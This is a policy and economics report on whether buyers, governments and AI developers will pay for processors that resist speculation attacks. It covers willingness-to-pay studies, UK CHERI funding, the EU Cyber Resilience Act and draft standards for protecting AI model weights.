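Researchers have tried to measure directly how much people value security and speed. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan, 2022) describes the most relevant experiment, in which people were paid to let a program slow down their own computers. Each day, participants could take a fixed sum for another 24 hours at reduced speed or return to full speed. The typical participant wanted $2.27 a day to accept a 10% slowdown, $4.07 for 20% and $4.43 for 30%. The three groups had only 26, 27 and 30 people.

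Over two years, $2.27 a day comes to about $1,660, which is more than many computers cost. In a second experiment, participants did simple office tasks on their own computers while the program secretly slowed one set of tasks. Only about 20% could identify the slowed set. When the researchers then asked participants how much they would want to be paid to accept a permanent 10% slowdown, the median answer was $127. The two figures differ by a factor of 13, so neither is a reliable estimate of how much users value speed.

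Even the lower figure is high compared with the likely benefit for a home user. If the chance of losing $5,000 to a speculation attack were one in 10,000 each year (invented numbers), complete protection would be worth 50 cents a year. Most home users would be sensible to refuse that protection if it slowed their computers by 10%. A cloud company that holds the data of thousands of customers could decide that the protection is worth the slowdown.

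Other studies have looked at what people will pay for security in household gadgets. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues recruited 180 Americans and told them their answers would decide which discount coupon they received for a $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. They estimate that participants would pay about $12 more, a fifth of the price, for a device with automatic security updates than for one with no updates. However, all the participants were interested in buying such a device, and they saw a label describing exactly what they were getting.

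In another part of the study, participants valued a device with no security label more than one whose label revealed poor security practices. They tended to assume an unlabeled device was about as safe as others on the market. A maker with poor security practices therefore does better by leaving the label off, which is consistent with Akerlof's argument.

Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, asked 3,000 British adults to choose between imaginary devices. Participants valued most of the security labels at between 27% and 63% of what they would pay for better features. They valued two detailed labels about as much as the features, except on televisions. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, found signs in real purchases that clear security information at the point of sale can increase sales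 of affordable devices, but they couldn't establish the cause.

Businesses also say they care about hardware security. In a survey of 1,406 people that Intel (2022) published, 64% said it was important for a supplier to offer security features in both hardware and software. But Intel sells such features, and respondents could call them important without paying for them. When Hastings and colleagues surveyed 306 people with no real money at stake, the answers for a 10% slowdown were five times as high as in the paid experiment. A better test of business demand would have companies choose between a faster server and a safer one at real prices.

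### If AI finds many flaws

A wave of flaws found by AI could affect buyers less than Spectre and Meltdown did. The 2018 disclosure was a single, dramatic event with names and logos. If AI led to a new disclosure every week, buyers might treat processor flaws as a routine nuisance, like software updates. Processor makers and cloud companies are also better prepared than they were in 2018.

More importantly, how much extra a buyer will pay for a secure chip depends on how much more secure it is than its rivals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that flaws cost a buyer $50 per server each year whichever processor it uses. If AI raises this to $300 for every processor, the buyer is much worse off but has no reason to change supplier. If the cost rises to $300 for two makers and stays at $50 for a third, the third maker's chip is worth $250 more per server each year. AMD's share price moved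 in a similar way in January 2018, rising when AMD seemed to have escaped the flaws and falling when it turned out to share one of them.

AI might not affect every chip maker equally, because some may use it to find and correct flaws before they sell a chip. Counting published flaws would be a poor way to identify these makers, since people search the most popular chips the most and an honest company reports more of its own mistakes. A buyer who chose the maker with the fewest reported flaws could end up with a chip that nobody had examined.

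Slowdowns are much easier for buyers to see. A large cloud company can measure how much speed a processor loses to repairs over several years, and can demand a lower price for the next generation if the loss is large. Frequent repairs that caused large slowdowns would hurt a maker even if its customers never learned about the flaws. They would also narrow the gap in speed between ordinary processors and safer designs. If an ordinary chip had already lost 20% of its performance to repairs, a safer design that gave up 22% from the start would be only slightly slower.

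As the problem got worse for every existing chip, a buyer would gain more from one that avoided it. In the example, a new maker whose chip had no such flaws could charge up to $50 more per server per year before the wave and up to $300 more after it. To charge that much, the maker would have to convince buyers that its chip was safer and produce enough chips.

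## Who would pay for more secure hardware now

By December 2026, governments, regulators and AI developers had said they wanted more secure hardware. Few had bought any, and almost none had asked for a processor that resists speculation attacks. The table lists separately what each group wants, what the law requires and what anyone has paid for.

| Group | What it says it wants | Rule in force | Money committed | AI as the reason |
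|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | Wide use of CHERI | None requires CHERI | Over £80 million since 2018, mostly for development | No |
| British energy and defence firms | CHERI in a few devices | None requires CHERI | Four projects due to start in April 2026 | No |
| US government | Safer AI data centres | None yet; the draft is voluntary | No purchase known | Partly |
| European Union | Safer digital products | Reporting since September 2026, design rules from December 2027 | Manufacturers pay to comply | No |
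| AI developers | Chips that protect models from theft | None | No purchase known | Yes, because AI is what they want to protect |

### The UK and CHERI

The UK government began paying for secure hardware long before the current AI models existed. The science and technology department's policy paper *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025) puts public spending on CHERI, which stops most memory errors, at more than £80 million, alongside £200 million from industry. The CHERI Alliance's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology* reports that almost £15 million of public money is going directly to three chip companies, EnSilica, SCI Semiconductor and lowRISC. That is more than the government had planned, since Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation* set a budget of at most £10 million for the competition that awarded the money.

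Paying a company to make a chip doesn't show that anyone wants to buy it. In 2025 the UK government advertised an £800,000 contract to find early adopters, and said in the notice that private companies underinvest in memory safety (Find a Tender, 2025).

In March 2026, PA Consulting, which runs the adoption programme, reported that it had worked with more than 30 organisations in energy, defence and telecoms and obtained 15 letters of support (Ravishankar, 2026, *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*). These letters are not orders, and some of the signatories may be suppliers. Signal Integrity Journal reports that the group of adopters also includes EnSilica, which is being paid to develop CHERI chips.

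Four projects that were due to start in April would put CHERI into a device that isolates the screens of high-security workstations, a module for encryption and satellite timing, controllers that adjust electricity demand, and equipment that restores power on local networks after a fault. These are small, specialised devices, so even if all four projects succeeded completely, they would have little effect on the server market. At the same conference, Bradley Finn, the department's head of cyber innovation policy, was still asking the industry for "clear evidence-based adoption stories" (Finn (2026), in *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*).

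The government says it is doing all this because of the damage that memory errors cause, such as the WannaCry attack of 2017. In July 2026 the research funder UKRI (2026) offered another £7.7 million for a centre to help bring CHERI to market. The offer came three months after Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox flaws that AI had found, but UKRI links the grant to the government's industrial strategy, so the money would probably have come without AI.

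Ravishankar also found that organisations adopt CHERI fastest when they have a deadline, such as a planned equipment replacement or a new regulation. If other buyers behave the same way, processor flaws found by AI will affect purchases mainly when a buyer is about to replace its machines anyway.

### The US government

American policy documents mention AI more often. In 2026 the standards institute NIST published a draft on the security of AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The threats it lists include AI-powered attacks, firmware tampering and weaknesses in AI accelerators. The draft also discusses confidential computing and the hardware root of trust, a component that checks a machine's firmware before it runs. In Wiley's summary, NIST does not ask for processors that leak less through speculation.

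Following the draft is voluntary. Wiley expects that parts of it could end up in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. Until then, a supplier can ignore it without losing sales.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation fund AI hardware that resists physical and side-channel attacks. It also wants the government to run test centres where specialists can attack such hardware. Neither proposal has a budget. TRACTOR, the existing DARPA programme that IFP cites, addresses memory errors in software by translating old code into a safer programming language.

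Some people who cite AI as a reason for new hardware also sell such hardware. Compare the Cloud's *Trump AI cybersecurity directive draws concern over hardware security gap* presents the case for enforcing security at chip level, on the grounds that AI systems can now devise new attacks. Its main source is the chief executive of X-PHY, which makes hardware security products.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

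The Cyber Resilience Act sets binding security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU, including processors. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* describes the classes of product that need stricter checks. It has been in force since 21 December 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

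| Type of chip | Class | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor without security functions | Default | The maker |
| Processor with security functions | Important, class I | The maker, if it fully applies recognised EU standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Tamper-resistant processor | Important, class II | An outside body |
| Secure element, such as the chip in a payment card | Critical | An outside body, or a European certification scheme |

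Security functions include encryption, secure key storage and protected areas for running software, if they help secure something beyond the processor itself. Server processors from Intel and AMD almost certainly qualify for class I. The class description covers a processor's microcode as well as its circuits. A laptop isn't in class I merely because it contains such a processor, but its maker still has to assess the security of the whole machine.

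A processor's class does not depend on how it speculates. A chip with no security functions gets the lightest check, even if it leaks more data than a chip with such functions.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The maker must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting platform was running by 14 September (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The duty also covers products that were already on the market (Jones Day, 2026) and continues after a maker stops supporting them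 (Addleshaw Goddard). It therefore applies to old processors that will never get another microcode update.

Processor makers must report a speculation flaw only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission, according to the legal definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026). Researchers' attacks on their own machines don't count. If AI found many speculation flaws and no malicious actor exploited them, processor makers would have nothing to report under this rule.

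Real attacks could also go undetected and therefore unreported. RAND (2024) says the first weaponised exploit for Spectre or Meltdown came to light only in 2021. Finding an exploit shows that somebody wrote it, but reporting an attack would require evidence that somebody had used it on a victim.

If a cloud company caught a customer stealing data this way, the processor's maker would have to report it within a day of learning about it, and also inform affected users. That could do more to change buyers' minds than another academic paper. The cloud company might not have to report it under this Act, which generally doesn't cover software that customers only use remotely.

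Most of the Act's other rules apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks of their products, deal with flaws throughout a support period, and sell products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Makers will probably still be able to sell fast processors, although almost all are vulnerable to some form of Spectre and a literal reading of the last rule could ban them. Under the Act, a flaw is exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively in practical conditions, and security must be in proportion to the risk. A maker can therefore argue that existing defences in software and microcode are enough. Regulators will probably accept this, because otherwise buyers would have almost nothing to buy.

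So far, the Commission has filled in details without changing these duties. In December 2025 it adopted a regulation that sets out when a national response team may delay passing on a report, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A delay could matter for a chip flaw that has no fix. The Commission's July 2026 guidance changed no obligations or dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

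The EU adopted the Act in 2024, before AI was finding flaws in large numbers, but AI could make the Act more demanding. If a maker uses AI to find 50 exploitable flaws in a new processor, it must deal with all 50 before selling the chip.

### AI developers and cloud companies

AI developers have an unusually strong reason to want secure hardware. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND's report defines five security levels for weights, based on the attackers each should stop.

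RAND's security level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and requires some care in choosing hardware. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed groups. It adds confidential computing, where available, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. Level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It requires formal verification of key hardware, as well as defences against side channels, such as adding random noise or delays. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve.

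Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A buyer who holds either view has little reason to pay for level 5 hardware.

A task force has since tried to turn level 5 into requirements that a company could put in a contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that more than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers from AI companies and chip suppliers. Their first draft, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in March. Accelerators that handle protected models would need:

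- memory that the host computer can't read, under the accelerator's own control
- encrypted connections between accelerators
- a built-in identity and secure storage for keys
- protection against physical tampering
- checks that only approved code is running

Chips on sale in March fell short of this. For example, the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on confidential computing in the server's main processor, so a leak in that processor could weaken the protection of a model running on the accelerator.

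The draft acknowledges help from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI but says this doesn't mean they endorse it. No AI developer appears to have announced an order for chips that meet its requirements. The task force itself aims only for companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

Thiergart and colleagues count side channels among the threats, but they rely mainly on isolation and don't ask for a processor that speculates differently. The most sensitive machines would have no connection to outside networks and would run only code that the company has tested and signed, which leaves an attacker few ways to run a speculation attack.

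Speculation attacks are also too slow to directly copy a large model's weights, which can take up terabytes. An attacker would need about nine years to read one terabyte at 3,500 bytes a second, the fastest rate in the earlier table. But they could steal an encryption key almost instantly, and the key might unlock a copy of the weights stored elsewhere. An AI developer therefore gets most of the benefit from protecting its keys, which is much cheaper than slowing down every processor it owns.

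Even an AI developer that wants more protection is under pressure to buy the fastest chips. IFP blames the same two market problems that Hastings described for chips: AI companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the first effect can be. A developer plans to spend $10 billion on accelerators. A more secure version costs the same but is 10% slower, so the developer would have to spend about $1.1 billion more to do the same work. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, the secure chips are worth buying only if they reduce the chance of a theft by at least 11 percentage points. If the total harm, including the developer's loss, would be $100 billion, a reduction of just over one percentage point would justify the extra spending. For any reduction between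 these two figures, the secure chips would be worth buying for society as a whole but not for the developer.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can get more chips. If it is already buying every accelerator its supplier can deliver, a 10% slowdown leaves it with 10% less computing power, which it can't replace by spending more.

More secure hardware also protects only part of what an AI developer wants to keep secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques behind a model, some of which an employee could reveal in a short conversation.

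Cloud companies already buy processors with confidential computing, but Intel and AMD build the feature into ordinary server processors, so a company that wants only speed gets it too. These purchases are therefore weak evidence of what cloud companies would pay for security. Choosing a slower processor because it leaks less would be stronger evidence, but no cloud company is known to have done so.

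### Chipmakers

A chipmaker has to decide on security features years before it can sell chips that have them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers must agree on these features with suppliers before a design goes to the factory. If it takes three years from specification to delivery, chips that a buyer specified in December 2026 would arrive in December 2029, too late for the task force's target. Buyers who wait for AI to expose a serious flaw before ordering safer chips will have to keep using existing ones for several more years.

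The maker also needs enough customers to cover the cost of the design. As a hypothetical example, if a secure server processor cost an extra $500 million to develop and buyers paid $250 more for each one, the maker would have to sell two million to break even. No single CHERI project or AI laboratory is likely to order that many. Ravishankar reports that suppliers respond strongly when several buyers ask for the same thing, so a shared standard could matter more than a large order from one company.

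Chipmakers can also improve security without any change in demand by finding more flaws before manufacture. Arteris says companies too often leave security checks until late in the design process, though formal verification tools from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens are already in use. It recommends checking for security flaws alongside ordinary design errors from the start. Arteris sells such tools, but its advice makes sense because a chipmaker can still correct the circuits at that stage.

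AI could make security checks on chips cheaper, and several chip designers are among the companies with early access to restricted models. Buyers would then get somewhat safer chips without asking or paying extra for them. But chip makers haven't published enough about their spending on these checks to show whether AI has increased it.

### What demand might look like

Buyers may barely react. As of December 2026, there was no publicly known theft through a speculation attack, and Intel's sales rose after the 2018 disclosures. The UK's experience with CHERI suggests that a technology can have years of public funding and strong official support before it has many customers. Early signs of a weak reaction would include new flaws appearing every month without affecting chip prices, European assessors accepting processors with the usual defences, and the 15 letters of support leading to few orders.

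A brief rush for replacements would require a more unusual flaw, one that was serious and hard to repair in software, and an unaffected chip would have to be on sale. Meltdown met the last condition, because AMD's processors weren't vulnerable, but software repairs worked well enough for most customers to keep their machines. A rush might also add nothing to sales over a few years. A cloud company that normally replaces 2,000 of its 10,000 servers each year might replace the oldest 6,000 at once, but it would then need no new servers for the next two years. Early signs of a rush would be companies retiring servers ahead of schedule and a sudden shortage of one maker's chips.

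The Cyber Resilience Act and the draft standard for AI accelerators provide some support for a lasting shift to secure designs, because both could turn general wishes for security into conditions of sale. Neither requires processors to resist speculation attacks by design, so they would encourage memory protection, encryption and tamper resistance instead. A shift in how processors speculate would appear in contracts years before it appeared in chips. A large buyer might require its supplier to state exactly what a processor can leak, or accept a lower benchmark score in return for a proven defence. Either would be strong evidence of such a shift, especially if the buyer gave AI discoveries as its reason.

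The most likely response seems to be more separation and faster fixes on the same kinds of chips. Cloud companies and browser makers reacted to earlier flaws this way, and the level 5 draft also relies on isolation to protect the most valuable models. These measures are available now, and separation also helps against undiscovered flaws. If buyers are moving in this direction, cloud companies will start giving each customer whole cores by default, and firmware fixes will reach servers in days or weeks instead of months. Chipmakers might lose little, because customers who share less hardware need more machines.
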